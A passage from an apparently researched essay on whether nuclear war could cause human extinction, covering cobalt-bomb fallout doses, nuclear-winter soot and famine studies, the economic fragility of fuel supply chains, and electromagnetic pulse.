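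| 1 gram per square km | Always outdoors | 2.0 | 7.7 | 16 |
| | Partly indoors | 0.8 | 3.1 | 6.4 |
| | 20 hours a day in a basement | 0.5 | 1.9 | 4.0 |
| 5.8 grams per square km | Always outdoors | 11 | 45 | 93 |
| | Partly indoors | 4.6 | 18 | 37 |
| | 20 hours a day in a basement | 2.9 | 11 | 23 |

At one gram per square kilometre, most people would live through the first year. Someone living partly indoors would take more than five years to receive a dose that would kill half of people if it came within a few days, and the same dose is much less deadly when it comes slowly. The health effects would still be severe. Doctors at the Soviet plutonium works at Mayak diagnosed chronic radiation sickness in more than 1,500 workers in its early years. Many of these workers had received a gray or more in a year, though most improved after leaving the contaminated workshops. Cancer would also become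 much more common. A standard rule of thumb adds about 5 percentage points to a person's risk of fatal cancer for each sievert, so 6 sieverts would add about 30 points if the rule, which is meant for much smaller doses, still holds.

Infertility is a more direct route to extinction, though people who write about cobalt bombs seldom mention it. Doses above roughly 0.4 grays a year can make men temporarily sterile, and women may become infertile at lower dose rates if exposed for many years. Births could therefore fall sharply during the first decade, even where few adults died of radiation sickness. But the dose rate halves about every five years, so children born later would receive less radiation.

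With Szilard's amount, however, most people who went about normal life would probably die within a few years, and sheltering in a basement might only delay their deaths. Survival would depend on thicker shelter and very little time outside. A person who spent 22 hours a day behind walls that cut the radiation a thousandfold, and two hours in the open, would receive about 1 sievert in the first year. Some people could live this way for a while on stored food, but growing more food in two hours a day would be hard.

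These doses don't include radiation from food and water. People who ate cobalt dust with their crops would receive an extra dose from inside the body, which could be serious in the first season, when dust lay directly on the leaves. But the doses also assume that the cobalt stays on the surface. Rain would gradually carry it down into the soil, which absorbs gamma rays, and survivors could speed this up by digging. About half of the gamma rays that reach a person on open ground come from within ten or fifteen metres, so scraping up the topsoil around a house and burying it would reduce the dose considerably. This would be practical for houses and gardens, but much less so for farmland.

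A popular illustration of a cobalt bomb assumes a dose rate of 10 sieverts an hour, which would give anyone in the open a lethal dose in about half an hour and leave the land dangerous for a century. That rate would need about 42 kilograms of cobalt-60 per square kilometre, 42,000 times the amount in the one-gram claim. Covering the Earth that thickly would take 21 million tonnes, nearly twice the world's known reserves of ordinary cobalt. The illustration could describe a small area close to an explosion, but people often read it as describing the whole planet. After ten half-lives, or 53 years, one gram per square kilometre would give about 2 millisieverts a year, roughly what people already receive from natural sources.

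### Where the dust would fall

No explosion would spread cobalt evenly. Even if one did, about 150 of the 510 tonnes would fall on land. The rest would land in the sea and mix downwards, and two metres of water stops nearly all of cobalt's gamma rays.

Rain and wind would then deposit more of the dust in some regions than in others. Most atmospheric bomb tests took place in the Northern Hemisphere, and about three times as much of their strontium-90 fell there as in the Southern Hemisphere. To kill everyone, a weapon would have to deliver a lethal dose even where the least dust fell. With Szilard's 3,000 tonnes, a district that received a tenth of the average would have 0.58 grams per square kilometre. Somebody living partly indoors there would receive under half a sievert in the first year and less than 4 sieverts in total. An attacker would need ten times as much cobalt to raise the fallout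 in such a district to the original average.

The southern hemisphere would be less safe from cobalt fallout than from ordinary fallout, because cobalt-60 would still be dangerous after drifting slowly south through the stratosphere. Nevil Shute's novel *On the Beach* (1957), in which cobalt fallout drifts south and kills the last people in Australia, is right that the fallout would remain dangerous. But in the novel a lethal cloud reaches each latitude at a predictable time and spares nowhere, whereas fallout from the bomb tests was far patchier.

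Slow settling would also give people time to measure the dust, store food and move to cleaner places, if they still had fuel and working governments. After a large nuclear war many would have neither, so the doses above are a poor guide to how many people would die if cobalt fallout were added to blast, fire and famine.

### Could anyone make one large enough?

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, argued that cobalt bombs could kill everyone. In the Future of Life Institute's *Dr. Strangelove is back*, he called a cobalt bomb arms race one of the most promising strategies for anyone who wanted to risk human extinction. Missiles and aircraft can carry only so much weight, but Tegmark pointed out that a bomb its owners bury at home as a deterrent or move by sea can be almost any size. He added that a hydrogen bomb might lift its fallout high enough to surround the globe, and that the cobalt's radiation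 would stay intense for much longer than anyone could last in a shelter.

His point about size is sound, and it answers the common objection that no aircraft could carry such a bomb. But the lack of an upper limit doesn't make a weapon of the necessary size practical. The fusion that released Szilard's 50 tons of neutrons would yield on the order of 10,000 megatons, about two hundred times the largest nuclear test ever held. That is between two and eight times the combined yield of the world's 12,187 warheads, if they average between 100 and 400 kilotons. Even the 510-tonne version would need a sixth as much energy, which is about a third of the warheads' combined yield at the higher average and more than all of it at the lower.

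These figures also assume that cobalt captures every neutron. Some would escape or end up in other materials, so the real amounts would be larger. Szilard allowed for this waste. He thought the United States could accumulate as much as 10,000 tons of heavy hydrogen in ten years without much strain on its economy, but conceded that the supply of a suitable element might set a limit. Mines now produce hundreds of thousands of tonnes of cobalt a year, so supply is less of an obstacle than it was in 1950. The work would still be a national project that would take years and be hard to hide.

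Sublette thinks it unlikely that anyone will ever develop a special weapon for contamination. Armies that wanted to use radioactivity would want it to act fast and stay local, without lingering on land they hoped to cross or occupy. Ordinary hydrogen bombs with a large share of fission already produce intense fallout in the first days. A possible exception is using contamination as a barrier. Tegmark mentions that General Douglas MacArthur suggested dropping small cobalt bombs along the Korean border to keep out Chinese troops, and that his request was denied.

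This objection only partly answers Szilard's argument, because he expected governments to threaten with the weapon rather than fight with it. But such a threat works only if the enemy knows about it, and no government has announced one in more than seventy years. The nuclear powers have found that they can deter each other with weapons that wouldn't also kill their own people. We can infer little from this about someone who, unlike these states, doesn't want to survive.

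### Cobalt at two test sites

The nearest thing to a cobalt bomb test took place at Maralinga in South Australia on 14 September 1957. In the first test of the Antler series, British scientists put some cobalt in a one-kiloton device as a tracer, hoping to learn about the explosion from the metal's radioactivity. According to Sublette, they considered the experiment a failure and did not repeat it. Later accounts often say that much less cobalt-60 formed than the scientists had expected. This suggests that it is too generous to assume cobalt would capture every neutron. It does not prove that a cobalt bomb would not work, as these accounts often claim, because a small tracer in a small bomb is weak evidence about a weapon thousands of times larger.

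Soviet engineers accidentally made cobalt-60 in March 1971, when they set off three nuclear charges underground in the northern Urals. The experiment, called Taiga, tested whether explosions could dig a canal between the Pechora and Kama rivers. The charges got most of their energy from fusion, so they left relatively little caesium-137, but their neutrons turned traces of cobalt in the surrounding steel into cobalt-60. Forty years later, only about a two-hundredth of the cobalt-60 remained, but it still supplied about half of the gamma dose at the site. Taiga supports the claim that cobalt contamination lasts for decades. It also shows that contaminated land can support life, since a young forest now grows around the lake that fills the crater.

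### Russia's Poseidon torpedo

In November 2015 the Russian television channel NTV showed a page from what appeared to be a secret military document. It described a giant nuclear-powered torpedo called Status-6, now known as Poseidon, that would contaminate wide areas of an enemy's coast and make them unusable for a long time. The government newspaper Rossiiskaya Gazeta speculated that the warhead would be a cobalt bomb, and Tegmark wrote that the weapon seemed to contain one. Both were guessing from the description. A large nuclear warhead without cobalt would also fit it, because exploding one in a harbour would throw up large amounts of radioactive water and mud.

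No public evidence since then has settled the question. Even the warhead's yield is unconfirmed, and claims range from about 2 to 100 megatons, according to the Czech site Volný's *Nosič jaderného Armageddonu*. Specialists also disagree about whether the explosion could cause the "radioactive tsunami" that Russian commentators have promised.

Russia is developing the torpedo and building submarines to carry it. On 29 October 2025 Vladimir Putin said Russia had tested one the day before, launching it from a submarine and starting its reactor for the first time. Janes, a defence publisher, still described the weapon as developmental when the defence ministry announced the launch of the submarine Khabarovsk on 1 November. The Khabarovsk left for its first sea trials on 16 August 2026, according to Russian military blogs cited in The Barents Observer's *Russia's doomsday submarine sets sail for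 the first time*, though neither the shipyard nor state media had confirmed it at the time. Work on a second boat, the Orenburg, began in 2025, and a base for the torpedoes is under construction on the Pacific coast.

Poseidon could devastate a port without threatening the human species. Each torpedo weighs about 110 tons, according to TWZ's *Russia's New Nuclear Torpedo-Carrying Submarine Has Been Launched* (2025), and the submarine Khabarovsk can carry six. A full load would weigh about 660 tons, including the hulls, reactors and machinery. Szilard's calculation involved about 3,000 tonnes of cobalt-60 alone, spread over the whole Earth from the upper atmosphere rather than released in the sea beside a few ports.

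## Would a nuclear winter starve the survivors?

A nuclear winter could starve most of the people who survived the explosions, but very probably not all of them. Soot from burning cities would darken and cool the Earth, and crops would fail. In the worst case that climate scientists have modelled in detail, a war between the United States and Russia sends 150 million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere. Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that more than five billion people would be without food by the end of the second year. On their figures, about a billion would still be alive. Scientists disagree about whether a real war would produce anything like that much soot.

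In 1982 Paul Crutzen and John Birks suggested that smoke from burning forests would block the Sun after a nuclear war. A year later Richard Turco, Carl Sagan and three colleagues calculated that smoke from cities could cool much of the Earth's surface for months, and called this nuclear winter. Research mostly stopped when the Cold War ended and resumed in the 2000s because of worries about India and Pakistan, according to a history by the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (2024).

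A nuclear winter would cause a famine only if the war set many cities on fire and the fires produced a great deal of soot. The soot would have to rise above the rain and stay there for years, the cooling would have to ruin harvests, and people would have to fail to find other food. A National Academies committee found that the most uncertain steps are the fires and their smoke, and how people would respond. There is stronger evidence for the steps in between, from soot high in the atmosphere to cold weather and poor harvests.

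### From burning cities to the stratosphere

Rain washes soot out of the lower atmosphere within days or weeks. The stratosphere, which begins about 10 to 15 kilometres up, has almost no rain, so soot can stay there for years. The severity of a nuclear winter therefore depends mainly on how much soot reaches the stratosphere.

A firestorm is the most likely way to lift the soot. In a firestorm, many fires merge, their heat rises in a single column, and air rushes in from all sides to feed them. Hiroshima had a firestorm and Nagasaki did not. A commenter on *A non alarmist model of nuclear winter* estimates that about 100 firestorms would be enough for a serious nuclear winter, though this is a rough judgement.

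Once soot is high enough, sunlight can lift it further, because the soot absorbs light and warms the air around it, which rises and carries the soot along. Coupe, Bardeen and colleagues (2019), in *Nuclear Winter Responses to Nuclear War Between the United States and Russia*, cite a 2017 forest fire in British Columbia whose smoke warmed the surrounding air by about 7°C and climbed from 12 kilometres to more than 20 within a few weeks. This is good evidence that the process is real, but the scale was tiny. The large Canadian and Australian forest fires of recent years sent up at most about 0.02 teragrams of soot, so 150 teragrams would be more than 7,000 times as much.

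The 150-teragram figure comes from a 2008 calculation by Brian Toon and colleagues. They assumed that the United States and Russia fired 4,400 warheads of 100 kilotons at urban areas, and estimated that the fires would send up 180 teragrams of soot. Later modellers lowered this to 150 to allow for more soot washing out in rain. The National Academies' large-war scenario has fewer than half as many warheads, and the committee wants future scenarios to include a realistic mix of urban and non-urban targets. So 150 teragrams is reasonable for a war aimed at cities, but probably too high for one aimed mainly at military targets.

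*Nuclear winter scepticism*, a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses an argument that Toon's team overestimated the soot by a factor of about 191, which would leave less than one teragram. The thread gets this figure by multiplying six corrections, none larger than 8.5, and a commenter disputed several of them. Moderate doubts about each step can multiply into a huge correction, but multiplying six guesses that are all biased in the same direction will also exaggerate the total.

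### 150 teragrams in two climate models

*Nuclear winter revisited with a modern climate model and current nuclear arsenals* (Robock, Oman and Stenchikov, 2007) simulated the effects of 150 teragrams of soot, using a NASA climate model that covered the atmosphere up to 80 kilometres. The soot rose into the upper stratosphere, and the cold lasted longer than earlier studies had found. About 37% of the soot remained after 4.6 years.

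Coupe and colleagues repeated the experiment with a newer model that had a finer grid, reached an altitude of 140 kilometres, and included soot particles sticking together. Larger particles block more light at first but fall sooner, so the soot took only 3.5 years to decline to 37% of its initial mass. After ten years, 19 teragrams of soot were still in the air in the older model, compared with less than 2 in the newer one.

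The cold is severe in both models. The simulated war begins on 15 May, and within two weeks the soot reaches the southern hemisphere. During the first six months, the ground receives 30% to 40% of its normal sunlight. A year after the war, the global average temperature in the newer model is 9.5°C below normal, whereas the last ice age was about 5°C colder than today. Summer temperatures fall below freezing over much of the northern hemisphere. Sunlight takes about ten years to return to normal, and the oceans take longer to warm.

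Two climate models with different designs gave similar results, which supports the claim that the soot would cool the climate. But these were the only comprehensive simulations of this case when Coupe's team published, and Alan Robock worked on both. Both simulations started with the soot already about 9 to 13 kilometres up, so they are not evidence that burning cities would put soot at that height.

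### The Los Alamos objection

In 2018, Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, tried to simulate the fires. They studied a smaller war, in which India and Pakistan explode 100 warheads of 15 kilotons. Robock, Toon and others had assumed it would put 5 teragrams of soot into the upper atmosphere. The Los Alamos team modelled the fireball, the spreading fire and the smoke over one urban area, then fed the smoke into a climate model.

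Their simulated fires produced about 3.7 teragrams of soot, not far below the earlier figure. Most of it stayed below 12 kilometres, where rain soon removed it, and the cooling was slight. But when they started their climate model with 5 teragrams high in the atmosphere, the simulated climate cooled about as much as in the earlier studies. So the two groups largely agree about the effect of soot in the stratosphere but disagree about how much would get there.

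In a 2019 reply, Robock and colleagues objected that the simulated area, in suburban Atlanta, held too little fuel to represent a dense Asian city and that the simulated fire was too short. The simulation also left out the heat that water vapour releases as it condenses in rising smoke, which helps to lift the smoke. Reisner's team responded with new simulations that had more fuel, and most of the soot still stayed low. They also accused Robock's group of overly pessimistic assumptions. Jehn (2026), in *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system*, notes that the Los Alamos data and code are not easily available, so outsiders cannot check the result.

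Research since then has given some support to Robock's reply. In 2020 a team at Lawrence Livermore, another American weapons laboratory, found that smoke reached the stratosphere from areas with a lot of fuel, while rain soon cleared it from areas with little. Tarshish and Romps (2022) found that condensing water helps soot rise that far. However, nobody has good figures for how much fuel modern cities hold or how rubble burns. Jehn finds that existing estimates range from nuclear winter being impossible to its being guaranteed.

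The Los Alamos dispute concerned 100 small explosions. A war between the United States and Russia would involve larger explosions and fires, which might loft smoke more easily. The Los Alamos result is therefore weak evidence of how much soot such a war would send up.

### From cold weather to famine

Xia and colleagues fed the newer climate model's output for six amounts of soot into a crop model and a fishery model. The crop model covered maize, rice, soybeans and spring wheat. They then estimated each country's total food supply in the second year. The table shows their results, which use the 2010 population (6.7 billion in the countries they studied). The second column shows how much too high the 150-teragram figure would be if that row's amount of soot were correct.

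| Soot (teragrams) | Overestimate in the 150 figure | People without food after two years | Share of population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 30 times | 255 million | 4% |
| 16 | 9 times | 926 million | 14% |
| 27 | 6 times | 1.4 billion | 21% |
| 37 | 4 times | 2.1 billion | 31% |
| 47 | 3 times | 2.5 billion | 37% |
| 150 | None | 5.3 billion | 80% |

The number of people without food falls much more slowly than the amount of soot. If the 150-teragram estimate is three times too high, famine still threatens 2.5 billion people. The estimate would have to be at least thirty times too high before the cooling stopped being a major cause of death.

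These figures also depend on what people do. Xia and colleagues assumed that countries stop trading food and use up their stores in the first year, and that people eat half of the grain that now feeds animals. They also assumed that each country gives as many people as it can 1,911 kilocalories a day each and the rest nothing, and that farmers keep growing the same crops on the same land. Xia acknowledged in Scientific American's *Nuclear War Could Spark Global Famine* that the study relies on many assumptions and simplifications.

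The assumption about trade matters most in the smaller wars. By the same method, ending the food trade while harvests stayed normal would leave about 5% of people, roughly 350 million, without food. That is more than in the 5-teragram row, where the extra grain diverted from animals makes up for the poorer harvest. *A non alarmist model of nuclear winter*, which rates the overall risk lower, also finds that a breakdown in trade would be catastrophic however small the cooling. Xia's team found enough food for everyone at 47 teragrams, but not at 150, if countries shared food perfectly, households wasted none and people ate all the grain normally fed to animals.

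The calculation leaves out factors that would worsen the famine, including the loss of fuel and fertilizer, sudden killing frosts, fallout, and stronger ultraviolet light through a damaged ozone layer. It also leaves out hardier crops, new farmland and emergency foods, which would reduce the deaths. Nobody has calibrated crop models for the dim light of a nuclear winter. Jehn reports that Pennsylvania State University and the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), a research group, have begun growing plants under simulated nuclear winter conditions but have not finished the trials.

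### The evidence in 2026

The National Academies reviewed the whole subject in June 2025 but did no modelling of their own. Their committee pointed out that some earlier studies assumed countries would fire every warhead, although about half is more likely. It recommended that several research groups run the same scenarios and compare the results, as climate scientists do for global warming. At the launch, its members said researchers should study the range of possible outcomes and spend less time on extreme cases, according to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*. Susan Solomon, who co-wrote the study, has described its omission of fallout as a major limitation, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Nuclear winter* (2026).

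Robock, Xia and Mian (2026), in *Willful ignorance of the global impact of nuclear war*, think the report confirms the basic danger. They now put famine deaths in the 150-teragram case at about 6 billion. They agree with the committee that the main unknown is how cities would burn after a nuclear attack, and they complain that no US federal agency will fund the research. Several other groups have simulated small injections of soot and found effects similar to theirs. One of them, Ranjithkumar and colleagues (2026), modelled a nuclear conflict in Eastern Europe. These studies make the climate results more credible for small wars, but they don't replace an independent simulation of the largest war.

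Jehn and colleagues (2025) found that even a smaller nuclear war would severely disrupt the food trade. Shi and colleagues (2025) found that extra ultraviolet light would reduce harvests further, but only in the most severe wars. Blouin and colleagues (2025) calculated that moving crops to places that suit them better could offset a substantial part of the losses.

The United Nations is also preparing a study of the effects of nuclear war, its first since 1988. The General Assembly set up a scientific panel in December 2024, and the secretary-general later appointed its 21 members. UNODA's *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War* gives 2027 as the date for the panel's report.

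### Why a famine leaves survivors

As people die, more food is left for each survivor. In Xia's worst case, the world's food supply in the second year is 77% below normal, or about 650 kilocalories a day for each person alive in 2010. Everyone would starve if this food were shared equally, but about a fifth of people could live if they got enough and the rest got almost nothing. Borders, distance, money and armed force would keep food from spreading evenly, even if nobody planned it.

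Harvests continue to fall after that, and in the third and fourth years crops yield about 90% fewer calories than normal. The food supply in 2010 was 2,855 kilocalories per person per day. A tenth of that would provide 1,911 kilocalories a day for about 15% of the population, or a billion people. If the loss of fertilizer and other farm supplies cut the harvest by another 70%, the highest figure Jehn cites, the rest could still feed about 300 million. If some of the food is wasted or doesn't reach the survivors, the real numbers could be a good deal lower.

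Most survivors would probably live in the tropics and the southern hemisphere. In Xia's calculation, the United States, Russia and China each lose about 99% of their food supply. India loses about 65%, which would leave enough for several hundred million people. However, the crop model may overestimate India's harvests, because it assumes farmers have all the irrigation water they need, and the cooling would weaken the monsoon.

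### Island refuges

Australia and New Zealand would be among the safest places. They are surrounded by ocean, which cools slowly, and are far from the most likely targets. Wheat would supply almost half of Australia's calories once trade stopped. In the simulations, Australian wheat grows about as well as before, or better, because the country is usually warmer than is ideal for wheat. Xia and colleagues expect that both countries would receive refugees from Asia.

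Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson (2023) compared island nations on their ability to feed themselves in a severe nuclear winter and on other signs of resilience. Australia, New Zealand, Iceland, the Solomon Islands and Vanuatu ranked highest. Their closer look at New Zealand was less encouraging, because the country depends on imported fuel and cannot make many essential parts. Its society could break down even if its farms produced enough food.

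New Zealand would also need to grow the right crops. *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply* calculates which frost-resistant crops could feed the country if it lost all trade, even with Australia. The calculation leaves out food awaiting export, mostly milk powder and frozen meat, because it would help only for a while.

A breakdown of society in these countries would still be a long way from extinction. Australia and New Zealand together have about 32 million people. If 99% of them died, 320,000 would remain, which is 64 times the forecasting tournament's extinction threshold of 5,000 people.

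### Food with little sunlight

ALLFED studies foods that people could produce in the dark and cold. Seaweed grows quickly and tolerates low light. Farmers could move hardy crops towards the equator or put up simple greenhouses. Factories could grow edible bacteria on natural gas, or turn wood and straw into sugar. Jehn, who prepared his review with ALLFED's help, writes that Rivers and colleagues (2024) found these measures could prevent many, and possibly all, of the famine deaths if countries kept trading and adapted quickly.

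That condition would be hard to meet after a nuclear war. World food stocks would last about nine months, so new production would have to start almost at once. Most of the research uses models rather than trials, and the factory foods need working industry. *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios*, which designs balanced diets for the 150-teragram case, lists damage to industry, energy and trade among its main uncertainties. Planning to feed eight billion people this way would be a mistake, but seaweed and simple greenhouses could help a coastal town survive without any international agreement.

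Fishing could also support a small population. Wild sea fish provide about 0.5% of the world's calories, enough for roughly 50 million people. In the worst case, the plankton and other ocean plant life that fish depend on would grow about 37% less, a much smaller fall than for crops. Half of today's catch would feed 25 million people, if they had boats and fuel.

### Luke Oman's odds

Luke Oman, who co-wrote the 2007 study, has given the best-known estimate of the chance that nobody would survive. In a blog interview, *Nuclear winter and human extinction* (2012), he put the chance at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 if a war produced 150 teragrams of soot. The estimate is based on the severe climate forecast that Reisner's team disputes.

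Oman based his estimate on the eruption of Toba, a volcano in Indonesia, about 70,000 years ago. He thought the eruption might have cooled the Earth about as much and for about as long as the 150-teragram war would, and humans survived it without modern technology. He expected survivors of the war to live mainly by fishing and by farming with little or no fuel or fertilizer. Humanity's survival would depend mostly on the southern hemisphere, which would get less of the soot. He gave the northern hemisphere a 20% to 30% chance of suffering materially worse conditions than after Toba, and the southern hemisphere a 1% to 5% chance. He also assumed that 1,000 to 5,000 people would be enough for humanity to continue.

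If extinction required a southern winter worse than Toba, these numbers imply that even such a winter would have at most a 1% chance of killing everyone. Oman did not calculate that figure, and the estimate is informal. He said he had never tried to make one before and could be wrong. Two colleagues he asked described the probability as "very close to 0" and "very low".

His main worry was that Toba might have been milder than he had assumed. Some geneticists believe that the human population shrank drastically around that time. If a milder eruption caused that decline, he said, the chance of extinction from nuclear winter would be significantly higher. Archaeologists have since found that people in South Africa lived through the eruption with no sign of decline, which makes it less likely that Toba caused the population to shrink. But if Toba hardly cooled the places where people lived,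 their survival is only weak evidence that people would survive a nuclear winter.

Toon and Robock's book *Earth in Flames* (2025) makes a more alarming comparison, to the extinction of the dinosaurs. The asteroid that struck 66 million years ago also set off fires whose soot blocked the Sun. But simulations of the impact use tens of thousands of teragrams of soot, at least a hundred times as much as the worst nuclear war would produce, and light levels fall below the 1% that ocean plants need. After a war that produced 150 teragrams of soot, only parts of the polar regions would get less than 5% of their normal summer light.

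Ladish's *Nuclear war is unlikely to cause human extinction* puts an upper limit of 1% on the risk of extinction from a full-scale war, which is a hundred times Oman's higher figure. Neither number comes from a model of how the last groups of survivors would live or die, and nobody has built a model that could show which is more accurate.

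## How much destruction would it take to stop industry?

A few hundred nuclear warheads could probably wreck the industrial economy of a country the size of the United States, even if more than 90% of its people survived the explosions. This estimate rests mainly on a computer model from 1987, and most economists who studied the question earlier were more optimistic. Stopping industry across most of the world would take a larger war, or one that cooled the climate enough to starve workers in countries that weren't bombed.

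People are harder to wipe out than industry because they live almost everywhere and need little: about 2,000 kilocalories a day, clean water and some protection from the cold. They can eat potatoes if there is no wheat, but a factory needs particular things and may stop if it lacks one of them. In 2021 carmakers built about 7.7 million fewer vehicles than planned, according to the consultancy AlixPartners, because they couldn't get enough chips, many of which cost only a few dollars. Large plants also produce goods more cheaply than small ones, so a few sites often make most of a country's supply of a product that many other industries use.

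Economists disagree about how far a single shortage spreads. Suppose that fuel makes up 5% of an economy's costs and that its supply falls to 5% of normal. If every activity needs fuel in a fixed proportion, total output also falls to 5%. If producers can replace fuel with labour and other materials, output falls to 0.05^0.05, or 86% of normal, under a standard formula (the Cobb-Douglas function). The size of the fall depends partly on how much time people have to adjust, because a country can breed horses and electrify railways in ten years but can't replace the diesel in its tractors in a week.

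### From natural gas to a loaf of bread

Supplying a large city with bread takes natural gas, diesel and electricity. Chemical plants make hydrogen from the gas and combine it with nitrogen from the air to produce ammonia, the basis of nitrogen fertilizer. About half of humanity depends on food grown with this fertilizer. Farmers spread it and harvest the wheat with diesel machinery, and trains or lorries carry the grain to a mill. The mill, the bakery and the pumps that supply their water all run on electricity.

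If the electricity fails, petrol stations can't pump fuel and water pressure drops within hours. Shops empty within days, because supermarkets rely on frequent deliveries. In September 2000, British farmers and hauliers blockaded fuel depots to protest against fuel taxes, and within a week most petrol stations had run dry and some supermarkets were rationing bread and milk. A lack of fertilizer takes longer to do harm, because it reduces the next harvest.

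The dependencies are also circular. Refineries need electricity, and the crews who repair power lines need fuel. Most power stations need outside electricity to start up. After Spain and Portugal lost power in April 2025, engineers restarted the Spanish grid using hydroelectric stations and electricity from France and Morocco, and had restored nearly all of it by the next morning. In a worldwide blackout, neighbouring countries would have no electricity to supply.

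Keeping a city alive takes much less transport than keeping it prosperous. About 0.6 kilograms of grain provides 2,000 kilocalories. Supplying that much each day to all 340 million Americans would take about 8,000 lorry loads. If each lorry made a round trip of 1,000 kilometres, the fleet would burn roughly 0.5 per cent of the diesel the country now uses. This estimate leaves out milling, water and farming, and it assumes passable roads. Still, it suggests that if a city starved, the cause would more likely be a lack of organization than a lack of the minimum fuel needed to deliver food.

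### Eighty warheads, and 239

For its 1979 report *The Effects of Nuclear War*, the Office of Technology Assessment asked a contractor to design the attack that would do the most lasting economic damage to the United States with only ten Soviet missiles. The contractor chose to target oil refineries. The missiles' 80 one-megaton warheads would destroy 64% of American refining capacity. They would kill just over 5 million people if they exploded in the air, or about 3.2 million if on the ground. A similar American attack would destroy 73% of Soviet capacity but kill about 1 million people, because the American warheads were smaller and Soviet refineries were further from people's homes.

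The office expected severe hardship in the United States, with mass unemployment that might resemble the Depression of 1929 to 1933. Much of the economy depended on cars, and *The Effects of Nuclear War* estimates that rebuilding the refineries would take years. But the office expected the government to ration fuel and put farms, railways and emergency services first. Farming used so little of the country's petroleum that food output could probably continue, and the economy would eventually recover.

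The same report describes a much worse outcome for an attack with thousands of warheads. Before their stocks ran out, survivors would have to produce enough to replace the goods they used and the machines that wore out. If they failed, production would spiral downwards, and *The Effects of Nuclear War* suggests that the United States might return to "the economic equivalent of the Middle Ages". In the Soviet Union, a failure to restore production could kill as many people as the attack itself.

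Sastry, Romm and Tsipis (1987) tried to simulate that race in *Nuclear Crash*. Working at MIT, they adapted a model of the American economy commissioned by the Federal Emergency Management Agency. *Development of a dynamic model to evaluate economic recovery* describes the original version, which divides the economy into thirteen sectors and recalculates it at intervals of three weeks or less. Each sector needs the products of others, so a fuel shortage can cut machinery production, which then delays repair of the fuel supply. Models that assume supply and demand always balance cannot show this kind of decline.

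In their best-known case, 239 warheads hit ports and the facilities that refine, store and move liquid fuel. The attack destroys only 8% of American manufacturing capacity and kills about 20 million people at once. In the model, almost 60% of the population is dead within two years, mostly from hunger, because food can't get from the farms in the middle of the country to the cities on the coasts. The 239 warheads equal about 6% of those now on missiles or at bomber bases worldwide.

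The table gives results from several runs. Deaths and destruction are those caused directly by the attack.

| Case | Manufacturing destroyed | Population killed | Effect on national output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal damage to every sector | 40% | 40% | Falls by about 40%, recovers in about 25 years |
| Same, but transport falls short for 12 to 18 months | 40% | 40% | Stays at about a quarter of normal for 25 years |
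| Same, but transport falls short for three years | 40% | 40% | Stays at about a tenth of normal |
| 239 warheads on the fuel supply | 8% | 8% | Falls by more than half in a year, survives at under a third of normal |
| Same, with mildly discouraged workers and slower repair of transport | 8% | 8% | Collapses |

An attack that destroys a fifth as much manufacturing can therefore do more lasting damage if it removes something everyone needs. This is the study's most important finding and is more reliable than the figure for deaths. Sastry and colleagues warn that the model can show trends but not exact quantities. They also say city dwellers might move to farming regions and grow food by hand, which would prevent mass starvation but leave even less industry.

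Many of the modellers' assumptions favour recovery. Banks, records and communications keep working, the government allocates resources well, and there is no fallout or nuclear winter. But the modellers had to choose how long transport would take to recover, and the table shows how much the results depend on that choice. They use "collapse" to mean that the national economy breaks up into regional ones, not that all production ends. They thought the country could probably rebuild its economy after an attack with two or three dozen warheads.

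The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they model different levels of damage. The attack in the 1979 study leaves a third of refining capacity, which might be enough for essential uses under strict rationing. The attack in the 1987 study leaves less than 5% and destroys the ports that would receive replacement fuel. Somewhere between these two levels of damage, there might be too little fuel left to repair the fuel supply system.

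### Economists who expected adaptation

Most earlier researchers had expected recovery, even from much heavier attacks. Hill (1987), in *Studies of Postdisaster Economic Recovery*, reviewed three decades of this work for the same federal agency. One 1967 study projected that after an attack that killed 90 million Americans and destroyed more than a third of the country's capital, survivors would still live about as well as people had in the late 1950s. Edward Pearsall conceded in 1968 that an attacker could in theory block recovery by concentrating on one sector, but thought survivors would overcome this with other suppliers, substitute materials, more manual labour and well-chosen investment. Hill also cites a proposal for makeshift equipment that could produce diesel from crude oil much sooner than a rebuilt refinery could.

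In *Economic Recovery*, Hirshleifer (1965) expected a period of privation after a nuclear war but thought past disasters gave no grounds for pessimism about eventual recovery. The evidence from Germany in the Second World War is mixed. After American bombers struck its ball-bearing factories in 1943, German firms used up stocks, redesigned machines and moved production, and American investigators later found no measurable effect on essential war production. But when the Americans bombed synthetic fuel plants in 1944, the plants' output of aviation fuel fell from 175,000 tons in April to 5,000 in September, and the Germans found no substitute.

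Germany also adapted well when it lost Russian gas in 2022. It avoided a deep recession, although some industrialists had predicted ruin. Rüdiger Bachmann and colleagues had calculated that an immediate cut-off would reduce national output by 0.5% to 3%. However, Germany had months to prepare and could buy gas from elsewhere, which many countries would be unable to do after a large nuclear war.

An optimistic 1973 model from the Stanford Research Institute found that the American economy would fully recover within about fifteen years, but Sastry and colleagues point out that its designers had built steady recovery into the equations. The model therefore could not show a collapse, so its result is not evidence that one wouldn't happen. After one simulated attack on refineries, national output nearly tripled in the third year, because the model assumed that replacement equipment took two years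 to build and then all arrived at once. Hill adds that optimistic models of this kind used peacetime relationships between industries and treated everything within a sector as interchangeable.

Greene, Stokley and Christian (1979), in *Recovery from Nuclear Attack*, drew on hundreds of government-funded reports and more than forty interviews. They found no single factor that would rule out recovery, but also no way to prove it would happen. They thought the main unknowns were how people would behave and whether anyone could organize them. They wrote for civil defence officials, who had an interest in a hopeful answer, but this conclusion still seems sound.

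### Electromagnetic pulse

A nuclear explosion high above the atmosphere could damage electrical equipment without hurting anyone directly. Its gamma rays knock electrons out of air molecules, and these electrons spiral around the Earth's magnetic field, producing an intense radio pulse that lasts less than a millionth of a second and can damage electronics over a wide area. The fireball also distorts the magnetic field much more slowly, which drives currents through long power lines for a minute or more. These currents can overheat transformers, the machines that change the voltage of electricity. An explosion 400 kilometres up has a line of sight to the ground for about 2,200 kilometres in every direction, though the effects are uneven.

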